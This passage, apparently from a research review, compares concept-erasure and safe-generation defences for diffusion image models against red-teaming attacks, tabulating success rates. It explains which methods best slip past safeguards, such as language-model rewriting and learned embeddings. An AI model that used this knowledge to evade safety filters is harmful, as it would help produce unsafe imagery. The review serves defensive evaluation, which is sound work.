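The table below shows results for UnlearnDiffAtk on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after each method erased nudity. The RACE figures come from the RACE paper, where 80% of attacks succeeded against ESD. The figures for Receler, STEREO and AEGIS come from *AEGIS*, and those for AdvUnlearn come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
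|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| Receler | Modules added to the denoiser | 64.79% | 17.26 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| RACE | Denoiser | 47% | 25.16 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 14.08% | 18.27 |
| AEGIS | Denoiser | 8.45% | 17.43 |

*AEGIS* compares its method only with the denoiser version of AdvUnlearn, on the grounds that concept erasure usually changes the denoiser. This makes AdvUnlearn look weaker than it is, because Zhang and colleagues recommend training the text encoder. The table in *AEGIS* also lists the denoiser version's success rate next to the text-encoder version's FID, though the two versions' FIDs differ by only 0.54.

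Against that stronger version, AEGIS is still clearly better on nudity, but not on the other concepts. When the erased concept was Van Gogh's style, 12% of attacks succeeded against AEGIS and 2% against AdvUnlearn's text encoder. For churches, 6% succeeded against each, and AdvUnlearn had a slightly better FID. A developer who runs the model on a private server could reasonably choose either. For a model with public weights, AEGIS has the advantage that users can't undo it by restoring the original text encoder.

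### Do further rounds keep helping?

Adversarial training alternates attacks and updates hundreds of times within one run, whereas a red-teaming programme usually works in larger rounds. These rounds are expensive, so it matters whether the third or tenth still improves robustness.

UCE and RECE are two simpler erasure methods. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without gradual training. RECE repeats this kind of calculation, each time against embeddings that bring the concept back after the previous edit. In the tests in *AEGIS*, Ring-A-Bell, which builds its prompts without access to the edited model, succeeded on 47 of the 142 prompts with UCE and 19 with RECE. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 113 with UCE and 103 with RECE. Repetition seems to help, but it helped much less against UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches on the edited model.

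STEREO also searches repeatedly, and it did far better than RECE. But its second stage uses a different erasing objective, so the low attack success rate against it doesn't show how much the repeated search contributed. The results for AEGIS suggest that the objective could account for a large part of STEREO's robustness.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, ran the larger kind of round with CEMMA, a system that hardens vision-language models. These models take a picture and text as input and answer in text. They don't generate images, and a safe answer is usually a refusal, so the results apply to image generators only by analogy.

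Each round of CEMMA has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites a population of attack prompts, and a second model judges whether the defender's answers are harmful. The pictures stay the same.
2. Every successful attack goes into an archive that keeps the attacks from earlier rounds.
3. The defender trains on the archive, with refusals as the correct answers, mixed with a much larger number of harmless conversations.

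The attacker can write a new prompt by rewording a successful one, transferring the structure of a successful prompt to a failed one, or identifying how a successful prompt differs from a failed one and applying that difference to a third prompt.

Shi and colleagues first let the attacker evolve against a fixed defender. Within five generations, its success rate on one benchmark rose from 38.6% to as much as 78.6%. Rewording alone soon stopped helping. The attacker also made little progress when all its starting prompts came from one family of attacks, and made large gains when families were combined. This again favours adding a second search method over running more rounds with the first.

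They then ran the full loop for three rounds, with 20 prompts in each, so the archive could hold at most 60 successful attacks. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the original, unevolved attacks ("static training"). CEMMA stopped every attack in nine of the twelve tests, and static training did so in seven of those nine. In the other three, some attacks still succeeded against both:

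| Model and test prompts | Before training | Static training | CEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VLGuard | 17.9% | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 66.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, a family of attacks used in training | 88.9% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

VLGuard is a separate collection of unsafe conversations. CEMMA did better in all three tests, but the tests were small. The VLGuard percentages are consistent with a test set of 38 or 39 prompts, so CEMMA's lead over static training is about three prompts for the first model and two for the second. The last row appears to be based on about ten prompts.

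The clearest benefit was fewer refusals of harmless requests. With AdaShield, a defensive instruction placed before each request, the statically trained model refused 40% of harmless requests and the CEMMA model refused 7.5%. Both models allowed 1.25% of the attacks from outside the training set.

Shi and colleagues report the defender's results only after the third round, so it is unclear how much each round contributed. They also tested the final models on fixed sets of prompts. A new evolutionary search against each version of the defender would show whether successful attacks become harder to find from round to round, or whether the attacker moves to a different weakness.

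### Damage to related concepts

More thorough erasure tends to remove more than the defender intended. Kim and colleagues measured this by checking how often a classifier correctly recognised objects other than the erased one in generated pictures. After "parachute" was erased, accuracy was 57% with ESD and 41% with RACE. The corresponding figures were 45% and 35% for "golf ball", and 57% and 53% for "church". RACE deliberately erases an area around the concept's embedding, and other concepts may overlap with that area.

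Erasing a concept is more likely to damage closely related concepts than random objects. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased individual flowers and dog breeds from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how often a classifier still recognised pictures of the others. Their own method, NLCE, requires no training. It first finds concepts related to the erased one, then weakens the erased concept's directions in the model's text representation while restoring those that the related concepts need. Finally, it removes the features in any parts of the picture where the erased concept is still active.

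The first column of results below is for erasing alpine sea holly, and the other two are for erasing ten flowers at once:

| Method | Other flowers recognised, one erased | Other flowers recognised, ten erased | Erased flowers still recognised, ten erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, attention layers only | 69.7% | 34.5% | 23.6% |
| UCE | 61.6% | 23.3% | 10.4% |
| RECE | 64.9% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| NLCE | 82.1% | 91.8% | 24.4% |

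RECE's repeated edits erased ten flowers almost completely, but also made nearly nine in ten pictures of the remaining flowers unrecognisable. Repeated editing didn't always preserve less, because when the researchers erased ten dog breeds, RECE preserved more than UCE, at 19.5% compared with 10.2%. NLCE preserved far more than either, but left about a quarter of the erased flowers recognisable. It preserved more of the remaining flowers with ten erased than with one, probably because in the larger test it applies an edit only when the prompt seems to involve an erased concept.

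Ordinary quality measures can miss this damage. When ESD erased alpine sea holly, the CLIP score fell only from 32.5 to 32.0, but about 30% of the pictures of other flowers became unrecognisable. A defender who checks only FID and the CLIP score on everyday captions could release a model that has lost many concepts close to the erased one.

The comparison doesn't include AdvUnlearn, RACE, STEREO or AEGIS, and it doesn't test NLCE against an adaptive attack. NLCE's aim also partly conflicts with AEGIS's. For nudity, AEGIS tries to remove the whole cluster of related meanings, because an attacker can use any of them, while NLCE tries to preserve a concept's neighbours. A defender erasing nudity needs to do both, removing "naked" but keeping swimwear, and so must decide before training which neighbours are harmful. The decision is easy for a flower or a dog breed, since all the neighbours should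 stay.

### Results on newer models

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. *AEGIS* also covers Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested STEREO, AdvUnlearn and their own method, AVCE, on two larger models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Flux 1.0.

Like STEREO, AVCE searches before it erases. It runs ten searches per concept for embeddings that reproduce the concept but lie far from its name, and combines the results into one embedding. It then uses that embedding to edit the model's attention layers, and fine-tunes them. The edits include self-attention layers, which carry visual patterns across the picture and receive no text directly. Erasing one concept from SDXL takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

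The table shows UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate after each method erased nudity. In the first two rows, AdvUnlearn is the denoiser version.

| Model | No erasure | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | AEGIS | AVCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 14.1% | 8.5% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 97.2% | 73.9% | 58.5% | – | 26.8% | – |
| SDXL | 96.8% | 85.6% | 72.4% | 70.2% | – | 13.5% |
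| Flux 1.0 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 85.7% | 84.1% | – | 15.1% |

AEGIS allowed about three times as many attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as on 1.4, but it still performed much better than the other methods on 2.1. STEREO's result rose much more, from 14% on the oldest model to 70% on SDXL and 84% on Flux.

Much of this failure occurs even without an attack. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues erased ten kinds of object at once and then asked for them by name. On Flux, a classifier recognised the object in 89% of the original model's pictures, 82% of STEREO's and 81% of AdvUnlearn's. The two methods had hardly erased anything, so an attacker had little left to overcome. Deng and colleagues ran the older methods with their recommended settings, and tuning them for the larger models might give better results.

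Deng and colleagues, who reported the low attack success rates against AVCE, also designed the method. Their attacks searched on the hardened model, but none accounted for how AVCE chooses where to edit. They also didn't test whether someone with the weights could restore the removed concept by fine-tuning the model again.

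## What do safe-generation methods gain from attack data?

Safe-generation methods can resist many known attacks without training on attack data. They teach an image model to answer an unsafe request with a safe picture, often of a similar scene. Most use explicit prompts that people posted online or prompts that a language model wrote. Attack data might make these methods more robust, but the papers introducing the leading ones include no direct test of this.

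### AlignGuard: preferring the safe picture of a pair

Developers of language models often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs where one is better than the other. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first called SafetyDPO, applied DPO to pairs of pictures. DREAM used the AlignGuard method to fine-tune models on stored lists of prompts.

The training data start from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories. As with Latent Guard, a language model wrote unsafe prompts and their safe counterparts, but this time the image model also generated images from both. This produced 23,690 pairs, of which 15,690 were used for training. None of the unsafe prompts came from an attack.

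Let e(x) be the model's error when it predicts the noise in picture x for a given prompt, and e₀(x) the error of a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

L = −log σ(−β · {[e(safe) − e₀(safe)] − [e(unsafe) − e₀(unsafe)]})

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the training. The loss falls when the model becomes better than the original at predicting the safe picture and worse at predicting the unsafe one. Liu and colleagues apply this loss with the unsafe prompt, and again with its safe version so that the model keeps following harmless requests.

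Training the model to refuse unsafe prompts worked less well than training it to draw a safe picture of a similar scene. When the preferred output was a black image, 21% of the test pictures were still unsafe, compared with 7% when it was a safe picture. The black image also raised FID from 71.0 to 85.4.

The table shows the share of unsafe images before and after training, with ESD, the concept-erasure method, for comparison. Each attack started from prompts in the AlignGuard test set.

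| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ESD | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unsafe prompts | 51% | 22% | 7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| SneakyPrompt | 57% | 21% | 9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 67% | 43% | 12% |
| P4D | 48% | 23% | 7% |

The attack prompts did only slightly better than plain ones against AlignGuard. But the test was fairly favourable to AlignGuard, because the same language model had written both the starting prompts and the training prompts. The attacks therefore reworded requests on subjects that AlignGuard's training had already covered.

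More data of the same kind didn't steadily improve safety. The share of unsafe pictures was 10% with a tenth of the training data, 16% with a quarter, 17% with half and 7% with all of it. The full dataset had a clearer benefit for harmless prompts, where the CLIP score was 32.3, compared with about 27 for the smaller sets and 33.5 for the original model.

### SafeText: moving unsafe prompts elsewhere

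*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) changes only the text encoder and uses no images. It draws on 30,000 unsafe and 30,000 safe prompts from Civitai, a website where people share prompts for image models, sorted with the help of a text classifier. The unsafe prompts are ordinary explicit requests and include no attack outputs.

Training minimises the sum of two averages:

average of ‖τ′(s) − τ(s)‖ over safe prompts s + λ · average of |cos(τ′(u), τ(u))| over unsafe prompts u

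The original encoder is τ and the new one is τ′. The first average keeps the vectors of safe prompts where they were. The other term shrinks as an unsafe prompt's new vector becomes closer to perpendicular to its old one. SafeText doesn't specify what an unsafe prompt should produce instead, so the image depends on what the unchanged denoiser generates from the new vector.

Hu and colleagues chose this measure because whether a picture is unsafe seems to depend mainly on the direction of the prompt's vector. When they rotated the vectors of unsafe prompts by a fixed distance, 99.3% of the exposed body parts disappeared from the pictures, compared with only 35.7% when they lengthened the vectors by the same distance.

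They used the same measure, the reduction in exposed body parts, to test SafeText with 200 prompts from each of three attacks:

| Method | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 79.2% | 68.4% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.5% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| SafeText | 98.4% | 100% | 99.2% |

SafeText did at least as well as AdvUnlearn, which computes new attacks throughout its training. The SneakyPrompt result is the most informative because Hu and colleagues ran that search separately against every hardened model. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion use a substitute text encoder to find prompts that map to places in the vector space where the original model produces unsafe pictures. SafeText has changed which prompts map to those places. Searching with SafeText's own encoder would be a harder test.

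SafeText also changed harmless pictures less than AdvUnlearn did. Hu and colleagues generated pictures from the same prompt and starting noise before and after training, then compared them with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical pictures. On COCO captions, LPIPS was 0.218 for SafeText and 0.512 for AdvUnlearn.

### TEA: making unsafe and safe prompts look alike

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also fine-tunes only the text encoder, but with far less data. A language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and five safe counterparts, called anchors, for each. An anchor may keep the garden from an explicit prompt but describe a woman in a summer dress. The training data contain no attack prompts.

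TEA trains two networks against each other. A small network, the discriminator, examines the vector of each token and guesses whether it came from an explicit prompt or an anchor. The encoder then learns to produce vectors that mislead the discriminator. The encoder's loss is

L = λ₁ · (discriminator's success at recognising explicit prompts) + λ₂ · (change in the anchors' vectors)

This adversarial training differs from AdvUnlearn's because it pits the model against a classifier and does not search for prompts that break the model.

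A mathematical bound explains the aim. Let R_u be the chance that an explicit prompt produces an unsafe picture, and R_a the chance that an anchor does. Then

R_u ≤ R_a + d/2

where d measures how well the best classifier of a given kind can separate the two sets of vectors. It ranges from 0, when no classifier can tell them apart, to 2, when one can separate them perfectly. If anchors produce unsafe pictures 1% of the time and d is 0.1, explicit prompts can do so at most 6% of the time. The bound covers prompts from the same distribution as the ones used to measure d. An attacker can choose prompts from outside it, so the bound gives no guarantee against attacks.

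In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA reduced MMA-Diffusion's success rate from 93.2% to 1.2%, Ring-A-Bell's from 98.1% to 0% and P4D's from 86.4% to 2.2%. Training TEA took about 5 seconds, compared with about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

Farashah and colleagues then changed parts of the method, using no attack data in any version:

| Version of TEA | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
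| Standard version | 1.2% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Anchors made by deleting the explicit words | 4.0% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Twice the weight on preserving the anchors | 11.2% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Training only on the tokens that name the concept | 28.3% | 0% | 7.0% |

The last version fails more often because the encoder spreads information about an explicit word to the vectors of other words in the prompt. Changing only the explicit word's vector leaves that information in the other vectors. A developer who tested only with Ring-A-Bell would have missed this weakness.

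TEA also works on newer models, though less well. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 42.8% to 7.5%. On FLUX.1-dev, with two of the retrained encoders installed without further training, the average fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Some of the remaining "successes" were pictures of clothed people that NudeNet had flagged by mistake. With LlavaGuard, a safety classifier that judges the whole picture, Ring-A-Bell's success rate on FLUX fell from 46.8% to 16.5%.

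### PromptGuard: a learned addition to every request

PromptGuard adds a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors, to the end of each request before the text encoder processes it, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The soft prompt works somewhat like the hidden instructions that developers give to language models, but its vectors don't correspond to any words.

Just over half of the 789 unsafe training prompts came from an existing research dataset and a collection of explicit material from the web. GPT-4o mini wrote the other 47%. Using the unsafe pictures and their edited safe versions, the developers trained the soft prompt to minimise

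L = (1 − λ) · E(safe picture) − λ · E(unsafe picture)

E is the error in the denoiser's noise prediction when it receives the unsafe prompt together with the soft prompt. A small error means the text steers the denoiser towards the picture the noise was added to. For harmless prompts, the loss is the error for the matching harmless picture.

The developers trained separate vectors for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, then joined them. On violent prompts, the vectors trained on sexual content reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 30% to 15%, while those trained on violent content reduced it only to 22%. Similarly, AlignGuard's hate module worked better on sexual prompts than its sexual-content module did. Ordinary training data can therefore protect against subjects it doesn't cover, which makes it more plausible that it also protects against unfamiliar wording.

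### Did PromptGuard pass a weak test?

PromptGuard was trained on natural language, but it also stopped almost all prompts from a version of SneakyPrompt that replaces explicit words with invented ones. The percentages in *PromptGuard* are consistent with 199 prompts per attack, with three still working in the invented-word test. The last column below is the attack's success rate with PromptGuard divided by its rate without it.

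| Test prompts | Without PromptGuard | With PromptGuard | Share of success rate remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sexual prompts | 71.2% | 1.5% | 2% |
| SneakyPrompt, natural words | 52.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SneakyPrompt, invented words | 46.2% | 1.5% | 3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 82.9% | 5.5% | 7% |

SneakyPrompt was a weak attack in this test. On the unprotected model, its invented words produced unsafe pictures less often than plain explicit prompts did. The attack is designed to get past a prompt filter, and there was no filter here, so the invented words only made the request less clear to the image model. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. On unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, SneakyPrompt succeeded 42.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for Ring-A-Bell.

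But the attack's weakness explains only part of the result. About 92 of the 199 invented-word prompts worked without PromptGuard, which stopped nearly all of them. PromptGuard also stopped most of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, which also contain invented words and were more effective than plain prompts on the unprotected model. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the MMA-Diffusion test while developing a competing method and found that PromptGuard lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 88% to 3%.

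The likely explanation is that PromptGuard doesn't need to recognise an invented word. An invented word works only if the text encoder gives it vectors that steer the denoiser towards an unsafe picture. PromptGuard's soft prompt acts on the same vectors and steers the denoiser away. Something similar probably explains why the AEIOU filter caught almost as many attack prompts when it was trained without any.

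PromptGuard's developers tested it on fixed lists of attack prompts, so the test doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who searches for prompts that get past it. Running a new search against each model can matter even for SneakyPrompt. When Hu and colleagues did this, SneakyPrompt was the most effective of their three attacks against both SafeText and AdvUnlearn.

PromptSafe, which also adds a soft prompt, provides the nearest test of an adaptive attack. It learns from 572 unsafe prompts and safe rewrites by GPT-4o, without pictures or attack outputs. A small classifier, the gate, estimates how harmful each request is and adjusts the soft prompt's strength to match. When Jing and colleagues altered the request's vectors to mislead the gate, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 6.25% to 11%. Interfering with the soft prompt's training raised it to 9.13%. Both attacks require more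 access than a user who can only type prompts would have, and neither involved searching for the prompt most likely to produce an unsafe picture, so the results don't show how well PromptSafe or PromptGuard would resist a full search.

### Ordinary data and attack data under the same tests

Yousaf and colleagues compared several methods under the same attacks, which makes it easier to judge how much attack data help. All the methods in the table change the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. DES moves the vectors of unsafe prompts towards a distant safe point. SAGE, which Yousaf and colleagues developed, adds two penalties to DES to protect harmless prompts. Safe-CLIP moves each unsafe prompt towards its own safe counterpart.

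| Method | Unsafe training data | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 80.4% | 42.7% | 98.1% | 82.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | Attacks computed during training | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| DES | Ordinary prompts | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0% |
| SAGE | Ordinary prompts | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Safe-CLIP | Ordinary prompts | 25.2% | 17.7% | 65.4% | 57.7% |

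DES used no attack data but was almost as robust as AdvUnlearn. The Ring-A-Bell rates are consistent with a list of 107 prompts, so the largest difference between the two methods is three prompts. Safe-CLIP, like DES, learns from ordinary prompts, but it did far worse. How a method uses its data can evidently matter more than whether the data include attacks. For AEGIS, too, changing the training target helped more than adding an attack.

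These attacks barely distinguish the strongest methods because they almost never succeed against any of them. Farashah and colleagues ran a harder test with UnlearnDiffAtk, the gradient search, after erasing ten celebrities from the model. The attack recovered a celebrity in 2 of 50 pictures (4%) with TEA and 3 of 50 (6%) with AdvUnlearn. When they erased nudity and ran white-box versions of UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, the attacks also had the lowest success rates against TEA. These results are the best evidence that a method can withstand a new search without attack data, although they come from TEA's own developers.

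Measuring what attack data adds to a method requires training that method with and without attack prompts. Comparing different methods can't isolate this effect. The ablations for AlignGuard, SafeText, TEA and PromptGuard change the loss, the amount of data, the safe counterparts or the training settings, but none adds attack prompts.

DREAM's fine-tuning experiment comes closest to answering this question, because its prompt lists included both I2P's everyday requests and the outputs of several attacks. But the lists also differed in variety and subject matter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using attack prompts.

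An ablation could add attack prompts to PromptGuard's training set while keeping the set's size and mix of subjects the same. Some of the attack prompts should come from a search against PromptGuard itself, since prompts of that kind helped the AEIOU filter most. An ablation that used only old lists of attack prompts could underestimate how much attack data can help.

### Effects on harmless prompts

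Adding a soft prompt to every request also affects harmless ones. PromptGuard reports that its soft prompt lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 26.52 to 25.96. Jing and colleagues found that PromptGuard lowered the score about twice as much, by 1.08 points, on each of two other caption collections. PromptSafe lowered it less on the same collections, by 0.65 and 0.44 points, probably because its gate weakens the soft prompt when a request seems harmless.

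Stronger training lowers the CLIP score further. For political content, raising PromptGuard's λ from 0.4 to 0.7 reduced the share of unsafe images only from 7% to 6%, but lowered the CLIP score from 24.3 to 22.3.

CLIP scores and FID can also miss specific mistakes, such as showing two dogs instead of the three in the prompt. Yousaf and colleagues therefore used TIFA, a test that uses questions about the objects, colours, numbers and positions in a picture to check whether it matches the prompt.

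| Method | FID | CLIP score | TIFA, all questions | TIFA, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3% | 63.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1% | 44.5% |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6% | 59.3% |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4% | 61.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1% | 56.6% |

DES slightly improved the model's FID score, but the model made more mistakes on TIFA, especially with food, where the share of correct answers fell from 84.1% to 71.1%. AdvUnlearn damaged the model much more than DES did and gave almost the same protection against the attacks. But training on attacks can't be the only cause of such damage, because Safe-CLIP didn't use any attacks and had the lowest overall TIFA score.

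Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage to the encoder's vectors for harmless prompts, which move closer together during safety training. They measured the spread of these vectors as the average squared distance from their mean:

S = average of ‖z − z̄‖²

DES reduced the spread, S, to 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to 72%. A smaller spread means that prompts with different meanings have more similar vectors, so the denoiser has less information to distinguish three dogs from two. SAGE penalises any reduction in S and also preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. It recovered most of what DES had lost, using 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the dataset Latent Guard's developers had created with a language model.

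## How much robustness carries over to a different search method?

In published tests, hardening carries over well to attacks that resemble the one used in training, and less well to language models that rewrite whole prompts. The best-tested case is AdvUnlearn, which trains a text encoder against gradient search. Compared with plain concept erasure, it reduced the success of one gradient search by 90%, but reduced the success of two strong rewriting attacks by only 64% and 36%. The models in these comparisons also differ in ways other than the attack used in training, and the reductions shrink when the attacker searches for longer.

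### Measuring carry-over as a ratio

The simplest measure of carry-over is the drop in an attack's success rate, in percentage points. But a strong attack has further to fall than a weak one, so a comparison between attacks needs a ratio:

carry-over = 1 − (success rate on the hardened model / success rate on the baseline model)

Both rates must come from the same attack. A carry-over of 100% means the attack no longer works, and 0% means hardening made no difference. The figure is negative if the attack works better on the hardened model.

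Suppose hardening lowers attack A's success rate from 90% to 18% and attack B's from 20% to 10%. Carry-over, the relative drop in success rate, is 80% for A and 50% for B, so hardening did less to stop B. Someone who tested only the hardened model would miss this and conclude that it resists B better, because B was weak from the start and still succeeds less often than A.

Using the original model as the baseline shows how much protection a method gives in total, while using a model with plain concept erasure, such as ESD, shows how much the method adds to that erasure.

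### AdvUnlearn's own tests

Zhang and colleagues attacked AdvUnlearn with four search methods. UnlearnDiffAtk adds a few tokens to an existing prompt. PEZ and PH2P build a whole prompt to match a target picture. CCE learns a new embedding from pictures of the erased concept, and the attacker inserts it into the prompt as if it were a word. The embedding can take any value, so CCE has a larger space to search than the other three methods, which must produce real tokens.

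| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | PEZ | PH2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% | 3.52% | 5.63% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Church | 6% | 36% | 2% | 4% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% | 4% | 6% |

CCE was the most successful attack on every concept. It recovered Van Gogh's style more than a quarter of the time, even though the defence would have looked almost perfect to a developer who tested only with typed prompts. Users of an online service can normally submit only text, so CCE mainly matters for models that people run themselves.

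These success rates are for the hardened model alone. Zhang and colleagues give no baseline for CCE, PEZ or PH2P, so the low figure for PEZ could mean that AdvUnlearn resists it or that PEZ is weak. PEZ's weakness is at least part of the explanation. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran PEZ against plain ESD, and it worked on only 5 of their 466 nudity prompts (1.07%). Against AdvUnlearn it worked on 3. The carry-over is 40%, but a difference of two prompts is very weak evidence.

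Zhang and colleagues give ESD baselines for two gradient searches. P4D's success rate on nudity fell from 71.27% with ESD to 19.72% with AdvUnlearn, and UnlearnDiffAtk's fell from 73.24% to 21.13%, so carry-over is 72% and 71%. P4D optimises the same quantity as the search used in AdvUnlearn's training, while UnlearnDiffAtk optimises a different one. Changing what a gradient search optimises therefore made almost no difference here.

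### Seven attacks on the same models

Chin and colleagues compared a wider range of search methods, including their own, ICER, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts based on feedback from earlier attempts. They tested six defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD, AdvUnlearn and Receler. Receler trains small modules in the denoiser against a search much like AdvUnlearn's. They generated three pictures for each new prompt and counted an attack as successful if at least one was unsafe and the result still resembled the picture from the original prompt.

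The table shows success rates for nudity. The last two columns give the carry-over with ESD as the baseline.

| Attack | Kind of search | ESD | Receler | AdvUnlearn | Carry-over, Receler | Carry-over, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | Gradient | 12.23% | 12.23% | 0.86% | 0% | 93% |
| P4D | Gradient | 33.05% | 18.24% | 3.22% | 45% | 90% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Gradient | 16.95% | 13.09% | 4.08% | 23% | 76% |
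| SneakyPrompt | Word substitution | 14.59% | 8.58% | 2.15% | 41% | 85% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Genetic algorithm | 11.58% | 0% | 2.11% | 100% | 82% |
| FLIRT | Language model | 34.55% | 15.24% | 6.22% | 56% | 82% |
| ICER | Language model | 48.71% | 36.27% | 17.60% | 26% | 64% |

AdvUnlearn reduced the success of every attack by well over half, including attacks that work quite differently from the search used in its training. The reduction was smallest for ICER, which still worked on 82 of the 466 prompts, compared with 29 for FLIRT and 15 for P4D.

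Some of these differences are uncertain because the counts are small. Treating the two models' results as independent samples gives rough 95% ranges of 84–94% for P4D, 74–88% for FLIRT and 55–71% for ICER. The gap between P4D and FLIRT could be chance, but the gap between either of them and ICER probably isn't. FLIRT and ICER used the same language model in this test, so a better language model can't explain why ICER got through more often than FLIRT.

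The difference between gradient searches and language models doesn't fully explain the results, since AdvUnlearn reduced FLIRT's success more than UnlearnDiffAtk's. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee much robustness to a different search method. Receler, which uses it, had no effect on MMA-Diffusion's success and cut ICER's by only a quarter. Its perfect result against Ring-A-Bell comes from 95 prompts that Ring-A-Bell had already released, 11 of which worked on ESD.

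Using the original model as the baseline raises all the carry-over figures, but they are still lowest for ICER. On undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, P4D succeeded 76% of the time, FLIRT 68% and ICER 84%. AdvUnlearn's carry-over is then 96% for P4D, 91% for FLIRT and 79% for ICER, and ESD's is 57%, 49% and 42%. These comparisons are approximate, because the undefended success rates are consistent with a list of 250 prompts rather than 466.

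Chin and colleagues also ran three attacks on larger models, with and without ESD, using 100 prompts and 500 optimisation steps:

| Attack | SDXL | SDXL with ESD | Carry-over | FLUX | FLUX with ESD | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 76% | 17% | 78% | 70% | 23% | 67% |
| FLIRT | 76% | 44% | 42% | 82% | 44% | 46% |
| ICER | 84% | 68% | 19% | 96% | 82% | 15% |

ESD is not trained on attacks, yet it also protects much less against rewriting by a language model than against word substitution. Training on gradient search therefore can't be the only reason for the order in the AdvUnlearn results. A defence may protect less against ICER simply because ICER is better at finding the weaknesses that any defence leaves.

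### A second comparison of ESD and AdvUnlearn

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two defences with its own attack, RPG-RT. This attack fine-tunes a language model over several rounds, using the target system's responses, whereas FLIRT and ICER leave the language model's weights unchanged. The researchers started from 95 I2P prompts strongly associated with nudity, generated 30 pictures for each and measured the share that were unsafe.

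| Attack | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 31.05% | 0.25% | 99% |
| P4D, whole prompt replaced | 32.14% | 0.67% | 98% |
| P4D, tokens inserted | 29.12% | 0.98% | 97% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.16% | 0.95% | 91% |
| SneakyPrompt | 8.46% | 0.74% | 91% |
| FLIRT | 13.86% | 1.93% | 86% |
| RPG-RT | 62.91% | 40.35% | 36% |

The order is similar to that in Chin and colleagues' results, but the spread is much wider. Judging by the first six attacks, AdvUnlearn almost solves the problem, but RPG-RT still got an unsafe picture from it two times in five.

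The same experiments also test a prompt filter against fluent rewriting, which the filter papers had not done. With GuardT2I in place, the two attacks that write ordinary sentences, FLIRT and RPG-RT, succeeded 25.69% and 32.49% of the time, while no other attack exceeded 13.44%. Cao and colleagues don't report success rates without a defense, so we can't calculate how much robustness carries over.

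In both comparisons, the researchers' own attack was the most effective against AdvUnlearn. They had more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the others, so an independent test might find a smaller gap. However, an interest in promoting FLIRT can't explain its middle position in both comparisons.

### Violence, styles and objects

Chin and colleagues repeated their comparison with 216 prompts for violence, and the pattern changed:

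| Attack | ESD | Receler | AdvUnlearn | Carry-over, Receler | Carry-over, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.11% | 6.38% | 6.02% | 43% | 46% |
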